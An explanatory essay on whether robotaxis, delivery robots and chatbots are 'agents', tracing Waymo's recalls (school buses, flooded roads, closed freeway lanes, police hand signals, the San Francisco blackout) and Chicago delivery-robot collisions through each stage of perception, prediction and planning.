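# Whether self-driving cars, delivery robots and chatbots are agents, and how their failures differ from human ones

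## What the question asks, and which systems it concerns

Self-driving cars, delivery robots and chatbots all work out their next step from the information they receive, without a person choosing each one. Engineers call such systems "agents". Philosophers used the word long before engineers did, mainly for people and animals, and they disagree about whether it fits machines. Companies have put these systems on public streets and on phones, where they avoid many everyday human mistakes but make some that few people would.

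Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, is a clear example. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. According to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Yet on May 18, 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo reported this to the US road-safety regulator in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In November, three more entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, quotes the department's finding of "an imminent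 hazard to public safety".

The two records are compatible. A count of injury crashes doesn't include a car that enters a closed lane and hits nobody, and Waymo said that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions. The company also began freeway service only in 2025, so an average over all its miles probably reflects city streets much more than freeways. Waymo compiles the crash figures itself, and a company that sells rides is not a neutral judge of their safety. It compares its cars with the crash rate of human drivers in the same area, adjusted to match where the automated cars drive. On its website, Waymo calls the data "unequivocal" and estimates that at least 841 people avoided injury. The gap is more than five to one, so the cars would still have the lower crash rate even if the human rate were overestimated by a good deal.

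Cases like this raise three questions that people often run together.

In philosophy, an agent is something that can act, rather than merely a place where things happen. A driver who steers between two cones acts, but a parked car that rolls between them because its brake failed does not. The dispute is over whether a robotaxi is more like the driver or the parked car. Some philosophers answer by looking at what a system does, others by asking whether its goals and reasons are its own.

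A tired human driver can also end up in a closed lane, so the outcome alone does not distinguish a self-driving car's failures from a person's, but the pattern of failures might. Seven self-driving cars made the same kind of mistake on one day in one region. This looks like a correlated failure, in which many copies of a system fail in the same way, often at the same time, because they share software or support. But a badly placed sign can also mislead many human drivers in one evening, so one anecdote is not enough to establish the difference.

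Whether the failures will become rarer depends on whether one counts crashes per mile or total crashes. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, but that accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more of them on the road. The rate matters to a passenger, but a city's emergency services have to deal with the total. A falling average can also hide a kind of situation in which a system keeps going wrong. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV noted the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over similar ones in May.

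### The engineering definition of an agent

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), the usual starting point, defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators, the parts that move or switch something. Engineers normally assume that the actions serve some purpose, so an agent in the engineering sense is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of an objective. The definition requires no thought, understanding or desire.

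If an agent is anything that uses sensors and actuators to pursue an objective, then a household thermostat is an agent. Its sensor is a thermometer, its actuator is the boiler switch, and its objective is the temperature set on the dial. With the dial at 20 degrees, the thermostat turns the boiler on when the reading drops to 19.5 and off when it reaches 20.5. A robotaxi runs a similar loop, with cameras and other sensors in place of the thermometer, steering and brakes in place of the switch, and a destination in place of the temperature. The car's loop is far more complicated, but the definition sets no minimum complexity, so both count as agents.

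That breadth is useful to engineers because it lets them describe any control problem in the same terms (what the system can sense, what it can change, and what counts as success) without taking up the philosophy. The thermostat also shows why deciding whether a system is an agent would not tell us how it fails. If someone puts a hot lamp under the thermostat, the room goes cold because the thermometer now measures the lamp's heat. Anyone can predict that failure from the wiring, whether or not they would call the thermostat an agent.

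Longer definitions exclude the thermostat. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) also credits Russell and Norvig with a fuller definition: an agent operates autonomously, perceives its environment, persists over a long period, adapts to change, and creates and pursues goals. A thermostat meets the first few criteria, but it does not adapt or create goals. In 1995, Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings distinguished a "weak" notion of agency, which requires autonomy, timely response to the environment, initiative, and an ability to interact with other agents, from a "stronger" one, which adds human-like properties such as belief, intention and obligation. Whether a given machine is an agent can therefore depend on the definition used.

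Bent complains that this looseness has become unmanageable since companies began building products on large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots. Bent points to two papers from the same conference that both centre on agents but use methods with almost nothing in common. One is about language models arranged in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, and the other is about programs that learn hide-and-seek and treasure hunting by trial and error. Company definitions of "agent" differ too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reserves the word for systems in which a language model directs its own process and use of tools. The technology news site VentureBeat used it much more broadly, for software that can reason and perform specific business tasks. Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, write that researchers in their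 own field, information systems, often call chatbots and personal assistants agents as a metaphor, because the software's behaviour resembles a human's, without meaning that it has agency.

The disagreement over what counts as an agent is not new. Wooldridge and Jennings warned in 1995 that "agent" might become a "noise term", and researchers have since built plenty of working systems without agreeing on a definition. The disagreement matters more when somebody has to measure something. If the designers of two tests define "agent" differently, a score on one may be a poor guide to performance on the other. The same disagreement would cause trouble for a law that regulates "agents".

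As a remedy, Bent proposes three minimum requirements. A system must have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, pursue objectives by planning over several steps, and keep some record of the state of its environment from one interaction to the next. These requirements exclude thermostats and basic chatbots, which turn an input into an output and stop. Systems that meet them are then graded on how "agentic" they are. The remedy would clarify the engineering vocabulary without settling the philosophical dispute. Bent accepts this, and deliberately avoids the word "agency" because of its philosophical weight.

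### Three kinds of system, and how many people meet them

Robotaxis are the most closely documented of the three. Potter counts 15 metropolitan areas where Waymo runs driverless rides. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* puts Waymo's paid rides at about 50,000 a week in May 2024, and InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reports that they had reached 500,000 a week by early 2026. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) uses regulator's figures to calculate roughly 357,000 rides a week in California in September 2026. The fleet is fairly small; a recall in June covered nearly 3,900 cars.

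Delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry restaurant orders along the pavement, operate on a much smaller scale. About 100 work in Chicago, all from Serve Robotics and Coco Robotics, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (2026). The robots rely on cameras and other sensors, and both companies employ people to monitor them remotely and help control them.

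Chatbots have far more users. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2026 that the company's Gemini app had reached one billion users, according to the Associated Press article *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026). That is Google's own count, and it includes people who rarely use the app as well as those who use it all day. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are similar products.

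At this scale, a failure that is rare per use can still happen every week or even every day. At 500,000 rides a week, a fault that occurs once in 100,000 rides occurs five times a week. If a billion people each asked a chatbot one question a day, an error that occurred once in a million answers would reach a thousand people daily.

The word "chatbot" covers two kinds of system. In the simpler kind, a person types a message, the model replies, and nothing further happens until the person types again. In the other, the model can use tools. The graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system as a language model plus a "harness", which is ordinary code wrapped around the model. The harness assembles the model's input, reads its output, runs any tool the output calls for (such as a web search or a program), and feeds the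 result back in. It repeats this cycle until the task is finished, with no person steering each turn. A language model in this kind of loop is a language-model agent.

When a customer wants a refund, a chatbot that only replies can explain the shop's policy and draft a letter. A language-model agent can open the order page, submit the claim, find that the form has rejected the order number, look the number up and submit again. If the chatbot gets the policy wrong, the customer may notice before acting on it, but a language-model agent that makes a mistake may cancel the wrong order before the customer has a chance to notice.

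The line between the two is blurry. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher whom Bent quotes, says that a model prompted once is clearly not an agent and that a system which plans, uses tools and works through many steps clearly is, with a "gray zone" between them. A chatbot that runs one web search before it answers falls in that zone, and the same product may reply directly to one question and start a long series of tool calls on the next. A reply can also change the world, but only through a person who reads it and acts on it, whereas in the refund case no person comes between the system's output and its effect.

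### Terms for describing where systems fail

An *operational design domain* is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which engineers designed an automated vehicle. Before the November pause, Waymo offered freeway rides in only five of its 15 metropolitan areas, including Phoenix but not Dallas. Limits this coarse can still include difficult conditions, such as the construction zones on some of the Phoenix freeways open to the cars.

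*Remote assistance* is help from people at a distance, who answer a vehicle's or robot's queries or take over when it is unsure or stuck. Waymo's cars in California made 161,824 stops for such help in the third quarter of 2026, about 4 for every 100 rides, according to Hubbard. The word "driverless" is therefore a little misleading, because people still help run the service even though no one is in the driver's seat. Remote help also makes it harder to say what the machine chose. When a Coco robot crashed into a Chicago bus shelter in March 2026, the company said that a remote operator had decided to take it through the shelter.

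*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a system was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. Vijay Kumar, dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, told reporters that dirt and snow make bus shelter glass easier for a robot's sensors to detect in winter, but that a rainstorm can leave the same glass transparent and much harder to detect. A robot that passed every test with dirty shelters could therefore have trouble detecting the same shelters after rain.

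*Capability* is what a system can do, usually measured as its average success rate on a set of tasks. *Reliability* is how consistently, robustly, predictably and safely it performs, and it needs separate measurement because an average can hide it. For example, two delivery robots could each complete 90 trips in 100 but fail in different ways. If one fails at random, its chance of completing ten trips in a row is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. The other might fail on every trip that passes a glass shelter, a tenth of the total, and complete all the rest. The robots have the same capability score, but an operator can route the second away from shelters and has no comparable fix for the first. Waymo's freeway trouble looks more like the second robot's, since the incidents cluster around cones and closures. Routing around these has proved difficult, though. Waymo told NHTSA that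 in April 2026 its cars drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix into construction zones that had been scheduled in advance.

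## How a self-driving car decides, and where its decisions fail

A self-driving car makes each decision in a series of steps, and a mistake at any step can lead to a wrong decision. Suppose a Waymo car travelling at 25 miles an hour on a two-way street comes up behind a delivery van stopped in its lane, while another car approaches in the opposite lane. The Waymo car can wait behind the van or cross the centre line to go round it.

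### One decision, from sensors to steering

Waymo's cars rely on cameras, lidar and radar. Cameras record colour and shape, which the car needs to tell a red light from a green one. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to measure distance. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has travelled 60 metres, and the object that reflected it is 30 metres away. Radar does something similar with radio waves. It produces a coarser picture but works well in rain and fog, and it directly measures how fast an oncoming car is approaching.

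The car also has to determine where it is. Satellite positioning can be off by several metres, enough to put the car in the wrong lane, so the software compares lidar measurements with a detailed map the company made in advance.

Detection turns all this into a list of objects. Neural networks, which are programs that engineers train on examples instead of writing instruction by instruction, do most of the detection. For the van, the list might hold its type, size, position and speed (zero), and the fact that its hazard lights are on. The software also has to keep track of objects that the sensors can no longer detect. If a cyclist rides out of view behind the van and the software drops her from the list, the car might pull out into her path.

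The robotaxi then predicts what everything on the list might do over the next few seconds and assigns each possibility a probability. It might give the oncoming driver a 90 percent chance of carrying on and a 10 percent chance of slowing to let it through. These estimates concern other people's intentions, which no sensor can measure. They also depend on what the robotaxi does, because a driver is more likely to give way to a car that has already begun to edge out.

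Planning is the choice of a path. A common method is to generate many candidate paths, give each one a cost, and pick the cheapest:

*cost = a × collision risk + b × rule-breaking + c × delay + d × obstruction of others*

The weights *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* set how much each consideration counts. Suppose that, after weighting, waiting behind the van carries a penalty of 6 for delay and 2 for obstructing the traffic behind, a total of 8. Passing now carries a penalty of 30 for collision risk, 2 for crossing the centre line and 1 for delay, a total of 33. The car waits because waiting has the lower total. Once the oncoming car has gone by, the collision penalty for passing drops from 30 to 1, the total for passing falls to 4, and the car passes the van. The numbers are invented, and Waymo's planner may work quite differently, but the example shows how a planner can reverse its choice when an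 estimate from an earlier step changes, even though the planner itself is unchanged.

Control software then converts the chosen path into steering, braking and acceleration, and corrects any drift. The car repeats the whole sequence many times a second with new measurements, so it can abandon a plan almost immediately.

Sometimes the software can't find a safe path. For example, a van might have its doors open and a man beside it waving, perhaps at the robotaxi and perhaps at someone else. The car can then send a question and its camera images to a remote-assistance worker. At Waymo, the worker answers the question or suggests a path, which the planner uses as one more input while the car continues to steer and brake itself. This works best when the car can safely wait. If an answer takes ten seconds to arrive, a car travelling at 65 miles an hour will have gone about 290 metres.

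### What the car learns, what engineers write down, and what comes from the map

Detection and prediction are mostly learned. Nobody could write down what a pedestrian looks like in every coat and posture, so engineers train networks on large numbers of examples. Planning usually combines learned parts with written rules, because a speed limit is easy to state and a company wants to be sure its cars obey it. The map supplies information about things that change slowly, such as lane boundaries, the positions of traffic lights, and the streets the company allows its cars to use.

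The three sources depend on one another. A rule against entering closed lanes does nothing if the detector fails to recognise the cones. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) describes roadworks as particularly difficult because the prepared map no longer matches what the sensors pick up after a sudden change to the carriageway, and the car has to work out the new layout from displaced cones, temporary barriers and workers' gestures.

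Newer "end-to-end" systems use a single network to go from sensor data to a path, without passing a list of objects from one program to the next. Engineers train the network largely by having it imitate recorded driving. In 2024, Waymo's researchers described EMMA, an experimental model of this kind built on Google's Gemini. It takes in camera images and directions and produces a path for the car. The researchers acknowledged two limitations, that it could handle only a few image frames at a time and that it used neither lidar nor radar.

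An end-to-end network can use details that a list of objects would leave out, such as the way a pedestrian is leaning, but engineers find it harder to trace a bad decision to its origin. If a conventional system drives through a closure, they can check whether the cones were on its list. A single network may have no such list. Developers can recover some of this ability to trace decisions by training the network to output objects alongside its path, or by having separate software check the path before the car follows it. A system can therefore be partly end-to-end, and many of the same questions apply to it, including whether it detected the hazard and whether it gave the hazard enough weight.

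Federal recall reports provide some of the answers for Waymo. Because Waymo owns its fleet, it can usually carry out a recall by sending new software or new restrictions to every car, without taking the cars to a garage. Manufacturers write their own recall reports and file them with NHTSA, so the description of each fault is Waymo's. Waymo left the space for the cause blank in its reports on school buses, flooding and the spring freeway incidents. Its descriptions of the defects are still detailed enough to place most of the failures in the chain, though with varying confidence.

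### School buses

When an American school bus stops with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, other drivers have to stop because children may be about to cross. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on while the arm was still out.

Waymo explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has features that keep the cars from holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. While a car was yielding to a school bus, the software could determine that the car was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle and should move out of the way. Moving would help a city bus trying to pull out, but a car should stay stopped for a school bus with its arm extended, because the bus is waiting for children.

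The features were not new, but according to Waymo the fault first appeared with the software release of August 20, 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September. That release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. The cars seem to have detected the bus, since they had already begun to yield. The new method then produced a wrong prediction about the bus, and an older planning feature made the cars move in response. In the terms of the delivery-van example, the software assigned too large an obstruction penalty to waiting.

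Engineers could easily have missed this mistake if they tested the prediction method only for its average accuracy. It became dangerous when combined with a feature that had caused no such trouble before.

The first event Waymo traced to the fault happened on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus and then passed it. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such incidents. On October 30, the company decided to send out a correction without waiting for its next regular release, and all 3,067 affected cars received it between November 5 and November 17. Waymo's Safety Board did not decide to file a recall until December 2, after reviewing several factors, including how often human drivers illegally pass school buses.

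Waymo connected 12 traffic citations to the fault. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the Austin, Texas, school district had documented 19 incidents by itself. Both figures could be correct, because a school district can record an incident for which the police issue no citation, and Waymo counted only the citations it attributed to this fault. According to The Robot Report, the district also asked Waymo to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses.

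Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, replied that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, but that "our behavior should be better". In the recall report, Waymo added that none of the cars had hit anyone and that they had remained fully able to detect pedestrians as they passed the buses. That defence is relevant because a car that detects a child can still brake, but a bus can hide a child from cameras and lidar just as it can from a driver. The law requires everyone to stop so that a child's safety does not depend on being seen in time.

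The update instructed the software to stop putting the avoidance of obstruction ahead of staying still for a school bus, but it does not appear to have ended the problem. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering nearly 3,000 cars, into whether the update had failed. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations occurred after Waymo said it had installed the update.

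There are at least two possible explanations. The correction may not have worked in every situation, or it may have worked but left other causes in place. For example, a car might fail to recognise a stop arm at an awkward angle, and changing the planner's priorities would not fix that detection failure. NHTSA's original investigation was broad enough to cover both explanations. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent to Waymo a week before the recall report, the agency asked about the system's ability to follow school-bus laws in general.

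### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down and drove in. ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* places the incident in San Antonio during severe weather and reports no injuries.

Waymo told NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on higher-speed roads its cars "may slow but not stop" for a lane that could be impassable. The cars had detected the hazard, so the fault lay in how the planner responded. Slowing down is reasonable for a shallow puddle, but a slower car can still lose control in deep water, and the surface gives little indication of the depth.

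Waymo did not explain why the fault was limited to faster roads. One possible reason is that stopping there risks a rear-end collision, because the driver behind may not expect it. A planner that gives much weight to that risk could slow the car as a compromise between stopping and continuing at speed. On a flooded road, the car would then still enter the water and still surprise the traffic behind.

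The recall covered 3,791 cars running the fifth or sixth generation of Waymo's driving system. On the day of the incident, the company restricted where and when its cars could drive, using weather controls and map changes to keep them off fast roads that might flood. This narrowed the cars' operational design domain but did not improve how a car responds if it still encounters a flood. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy in May, and NHTSA told it to file an amended report describing that remedy.

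The restrictions depend on someone predicting where water will collect, and heavy rain can flood streets nobody expected to flood. The restrictions began on April 20, but they evidently did not keep the cars out of all the water. CBS News reports that Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas in May because robotaxis were entering flooded streets. A Waymo spokesperson told ABC News that the company was working on further software safeguards.

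### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began freeway service in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. The first incidents that led to a freeway recall came five months later in Phoenix, where one car missed the ramp-closure signs on April 11, 2026, and five more did on April 19, according to Waymo's report to NHTSA.

Missing a sign is a detection failure, although better information about scheduled closures could have kept the cars off the ramps before their sensors were needed. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it improved how its operations staff and cars handled closures. Then, on May 18, the seven Bay Area cars drove between the cones.

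Waymo said that in the Bay Area incidents the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The second cause is a planning failure. It could arise when a slow lorry is in the open lane and the lane behind the cones is empty. A planner that gives a lot of weight to avoiding the lorry and little to avoiding the cones will choose the closed lane, even if the software has identified every cone correctly.

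Elliot Slade told CBS News that he and his fiancée were riding in a self-driving car in May when it drove through a construction zone, sped up despite the signs and lights, and police chased it. He thought the couple were going to die. The car eventually left the freeway and pulled into a residential area.

Waymo's safety committee halted freeway driving again after the May incidents, and the Safety Board decided on a recall on June 8. The first version of the recall report, which NHTSA received on June 17, only outlined the remedy. By the time Waymo amended the report on July 2, it had installed new software in all 3,871 affected cars. Freeway rides began returning on June 25, four days before the last car received the update.

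The remedy improved the recognition of construction zones and raised their priority relative to other hazards. It also made a car slow down if it detected that it might already be inside one, which limits the harm when the first two measures fail. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and give remote workers more ways to help a car that had entered a closure.

Waymo extended its freeway service to Austin in September. The next incidents in the recall record began on October 1. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight through November 6 and three more on November 9. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* adds that the cars in the first eight incidents had misread closures marked by cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles, and that a car could continue at high speed after entering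 the closed lane. The June remedy had addressed both weaknesses.

On November 6, Waymo changed its operations to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall report quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Like the flood measures, this change restricted where the cars went. It failed three days later, when the three cars entered the Route 101 closure near Burlingame. Waymo added more restrictions on November 10 and 11.

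California's Department of Motor Vehicles also cited an incident on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Highway Patrol officers were creating a traffic break, in which police vehicles hold back the cars behind them to clear the road ahead. A Waymo car tried to pass them, and Rivers reports that it briefly used the shoulder. He dates this a day after the three Burlingame cars, so it probably falls outside the recall's count of eleven. It may also be a different sort of mistake, because a traffic break has no cones or fixed boundary. A car could detect the police vehicles and predict their speed correctly, yet treat them as slow traffic to overtake.

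The DMV's freeway ban, issued on November 11, covers driverless testing as well as passenger trips. The department will lift the ban only after Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action and that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo may still test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. The company also suspended driverless freeway trips in its other cities.

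On November 19, Waymo filed a recall covering 4,488 cars. It applied to both generations of the driving system, while the June recall covered only the fifth. The temporary remedy was to keep the cars off freeways, and at the end of November Waymo was still working on a permanent one.

Waymo told Reuters, The Straits Times' source, that a car may enter a closed lane in "unusual circumstances", and that none of the incidents caused a collision or an injury. It told CBS News that its service remained safe on surface streets, but that is little evidence of how well the cars handle a closed freeway lane. It would help to know how many closures the cars encountered and avoided.

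Without that number, we also can't tell how well the June remedy worked. Waymo reported thirteen incidents in April and May and eleven in October and November. The remedy may have reduced the rate by a lot if the cars drove far more freeway miles in the autumn, but it achieved little if they drove about the same distance. Either way, the kind of incident Waymo designed it to prevent kept happening.

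Infobae reports that transport unions and road workers' associations have renewed their warnings about driverless cars near maintenance crews, because eye contact between a worker and a driver often prevents an accident. A worker beside a Waymo car has no driver to look at, and cannot tell whether the car has recognised the cones until he sees whether it turns away from them.

### An order the car did not remember

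Waymo filed a second recall on November 19, also for 4,488 cars, over intersections where police direct traffic by hand. The recall followed a collision that AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* dates to May 8, 2026.

A Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Cross-traffic then came between the car and the officer. When the intersection looked clear, the car set off, although the officer had not waved it on. It hit a vehicle that emerged from behind an obstruction. Tiền Phong reports that Waymo found the software had not properly maintained the officer's instruction while he was out of sight.

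This case resembles that of the cyclist who disappears behind the van, except that the software had to remember an order as well as a person. The detector had read the officer's gesture correctly, but the link between detection and planning failed. The order stopped affecting the plan when the officer dropped out of view, as if it applied only to the current image. A human driver who loses sight of the officer will usually assume that the last instruction still applies.

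Waymo said this was the only collision it had linked to the fault. It completed a software update on November 6, about two weeks before the recall became public. AutoSpies, a car-enthusiast site, attributes part of the delay to discussions between Waymo and NHTSA about how robotaxis should respond to manual traffic control. This failure has a narrower cause than the freeway incidents, so the fix may be easier to test. Engineers can repeatedly stage the scene, with a stopped car, a hidden officer and an empty intersection, and check whether the robotaxi waits.

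### The San Francisco blackout

Most of these failures involve a car that moved when it should have stayed still or gone elsewhere, but cars can also fail by stopping. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across a large part of the city, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets and added to the congestion.

Waymo said that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where each vehicle halts and then takes its turn, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout. At some of these signals, a car sent a request for a remote worker to confirm that it had interpreted the scene correctly before it went ahead. Such requests usually arrive one at a time from different parts of the city, but that day they arrived together and the workers could not keep up.

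A system that copes comfortably with its normal load of requests can be overwhelmed when that load doubles. In another invented example, ten workers each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. If 15 requests arrive each minute, nobody waits long. If 30 arrive each minute, the queue grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait another 15 minutes for an answer. Stationary cars also block other traffic, including other robotaxis, which may then send requests of their own.

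The failure therefore lay in remote assistance, the last step in the process. Asking for help before crossing an intersection where the traffic lights were out was cautious, and probably a good choice for a single car. The problem arose because hundreds of cars followed the same policy and relied on the same pool of helpers. Even thorough testing of one car at one broken traffic light would not have exposed it.

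Waymo replied that it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was smaller, and that it would adapt them to its current size. It planned to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This should shorten the queue of requests, but it also removes a human check from some crossings, so the cars might make a few mistakes that a remote worker would have caught. A company could keep more of these checks without long queues by hiring enough remote workers for a citywide emergency, but most of them would have little to do on any other day.

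## How a delivery robot travels a pavement, and where it gets stuck or collides

A delivery robot chooses its path through much the same steps as a self-driving car, but it travels at walking pace among people on foot. Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents* puts a Coco robot's top speed at about 5 miles an hour. Kinetic energy is proportional to mass and to the square of speed, so if a loaded robot weighs 100 kilograms, it carries about 250 joules at that speed, while a two-tonne car at 25 miles an hour carries about 125,000. The robot can also stop in roughly a metre, so most of its mistakes should do far less damage than a car's.

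In other ways the pavement is harder than the road. Lanes, signals and rules of priority let a self-driving car predict fairly well where another vehicle will be in three seconds. People on a pavement walk in both directions on either side, stop to check a phone, or step out of a shop without looking. When two of them meet head on, they usually settle who goes which way with a glance or a slight turn of the shoulders. Serve's robots have lights shaped like eyes, but a pedestrian can't tell from them whether the robot has detected him.

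The law provides only some of the rules a delivery robot needs. More than 20 US states class delivery robots as pedestrians, according to Engadget's *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think*. In Pennsylvania, one of those states, drivers must yield to the robots at crosswalks, and the robots must give way to pedestrians and cyclists, according to Hindustan Times' *Retired college professor, 78, arrested for blocking delivery robot in Philadelphia*. These rules settle who has priority, but not which side of a pushchair to pass on. Other rules depend on understanding what a sign means. In 2022 a Serve robot drove under police tape into an active crime scene in Hollywood, according to 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Drives Through Bus Stop Shelter, Shattering Glass Everywhere*. The tape left plenty of room for a low robot to pass beneath it.

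Robots can also get stuck in crowds. Pedestrians might turn or speed up, so the further ahead a robot plans, the more room it has to leave around each one. In a dense crowd these margins overlap until no path appears free and the robot stops, which roboticists call the "freezing robot" problem. A person in the same crowd keeps walking because she expects others to make room for her, and they usually do.

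### How companies divide the work between robot and person

Coco's robots have laser sensors, and their cameras cover every direction. Serve's robots use several cameras and three internal sensors. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, compares this arrangement to slices of Swiss cheese, with one slice covering the holes in another.

Serve's engineers wrote much of the navigation logic by hand. In late 2026 the company announced a model that draws on delivery data from its fleet of more than 2,000 robots and uses lidar and cameras to interpret people's intentions. Boursorama's *Serve Robotics lance un modèle d'IA pour des robots plus rapides* reports Serve's claims that the model cut human interventions by a third and raised speed in crowded places by more than 50 percent. Neither figure measures safety. If the robots actually move 50 percent faster, rather than just stopping less, each one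 carries more than twice the kinetic energy. Data from one city may be a poor guide to another. In Lichtenberg (2025), *Confused by baby goats, having car nightmares, struggling to move from LA*, Serve's co-founder MJ Burk Chun said robots had trouble with the move from Los Angeles to Miami Beach, and with baby goats.

The companies rely on people to different degrees. Coco once had remote drivers steer its robots for the whole trip, but now leaves most of the driving to software and has supervisors step in when necessary. Serve's supervisors watch deliveries remotely and intervene at complex obstacles or safety problems. Starship, an Estonian company with several thousand robots around the world, doesn't monitor each one constantly, but an office team takes control when a robot needs help. Starship's head of operations, Pepe Aaviksoo, says in ERR News' *Starship plans software changes to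 improve delivery robots' safety* that constant monitoring would be neither physically possible nor economically sustainable.

Waymo's remote workers suggest a path while the car steers itself, but a delivery robot's supervisor may drive it directly. A collision may therefore result from a mistake by the software or the supervisor, or from a bad handover between them, and outsiders often struggle to tell which.

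### The Chicago bus shelters

On March 22, 2026, a Serve robot drove into a bus shelter in Chicago's West Town and shattered its glass side panel. None of the robot's three sensor systems detected the glass, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1567* (2026). Kashani called this unusual because one sensor normally catches what another misses.

Three sensors give much less protection if they all tend to miss the same obstacles. If each misses one obstacle in 1,000 and the misses are unrelated, all three will miss the same obstacle one time in a billion. Clean glass can make the misses related, because light passes through it. A camera records the street behind the pane, and much of a laser pulse passes through to whatever is there. If all of Serve's systems rely on light, when one misses a pane, the others probably will too.

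Malakhi Hopkins, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, told reporters that he was developing an ultrasonic sensor to detect glass, which reflects sound. Adding such a sensor should help more than adding another camera, since it has different weaknesses. Serve first slowed its robots near bus shelters, and later updated their perception software and hardware. Halving a robot's speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter, which might keep the pane from breaking, but it doesn't make the glass easier to detect. Slowing down near shelters also requires the robot to have some other way to know that one is nearby.

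The Coco crash, in which a remote operator took the robot through a shelter, happened two days later in another part of the city. The operator was trying to get round a post, and dull light had again made the glass hard to detect. Carl Hansen, Coco's head of government relations and safety, said in an account that GRASP Lab reproduces that the crash "was not a sensor malfunction". The operator was probably relying on images from the robot's own cameras and, if so, was poorly placed to notice anything they failed to show. Coco has since told its operators never to take a robot through a shelter, even if the way looks clear.

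### When stopping causes the harm

On September 12, 2025, Mark Chaney, a disability advocate with cerebral palsy, was riding his mobility scooter in West Hollywood when a Serve robot repeatedly moved into his path. Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025) quotes Serve as saying that the system meant to predict pedestrians' intentions and yield to them "instead caused the robot to impede their way". The sensors had evidently detected him, so the fault was in the robot's prediction or its choice of path.

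Two people can make the same mistake by stepping aside in the same direction, but they usually laugh and one waves the other past. Chaney couldn't settle it that way with the robot. He said its movements looked intentional because it blocked him wherever he went. A robot that kept revising its prediction as he changed course could produce that pattern without aiming to block him, though Serve didn't publish enough detail to confirm this.

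The robot then sensed a person close by and came to a full stop, which Serve calls its "fail-safe state". Chaney was accelerating to get round the robot and ran into it. He said his scooter had malfunctioned since.

Engineers make stopping the default because a stationary robot can't run anyone over. But a person nearby may have planned his path expecting the robot to keep moving. A scooter at 4 miles an hour travels about 1.8 metres in the second or so its rider might need to react before braking. If the robot stops a metre in front of him, he will hit it.

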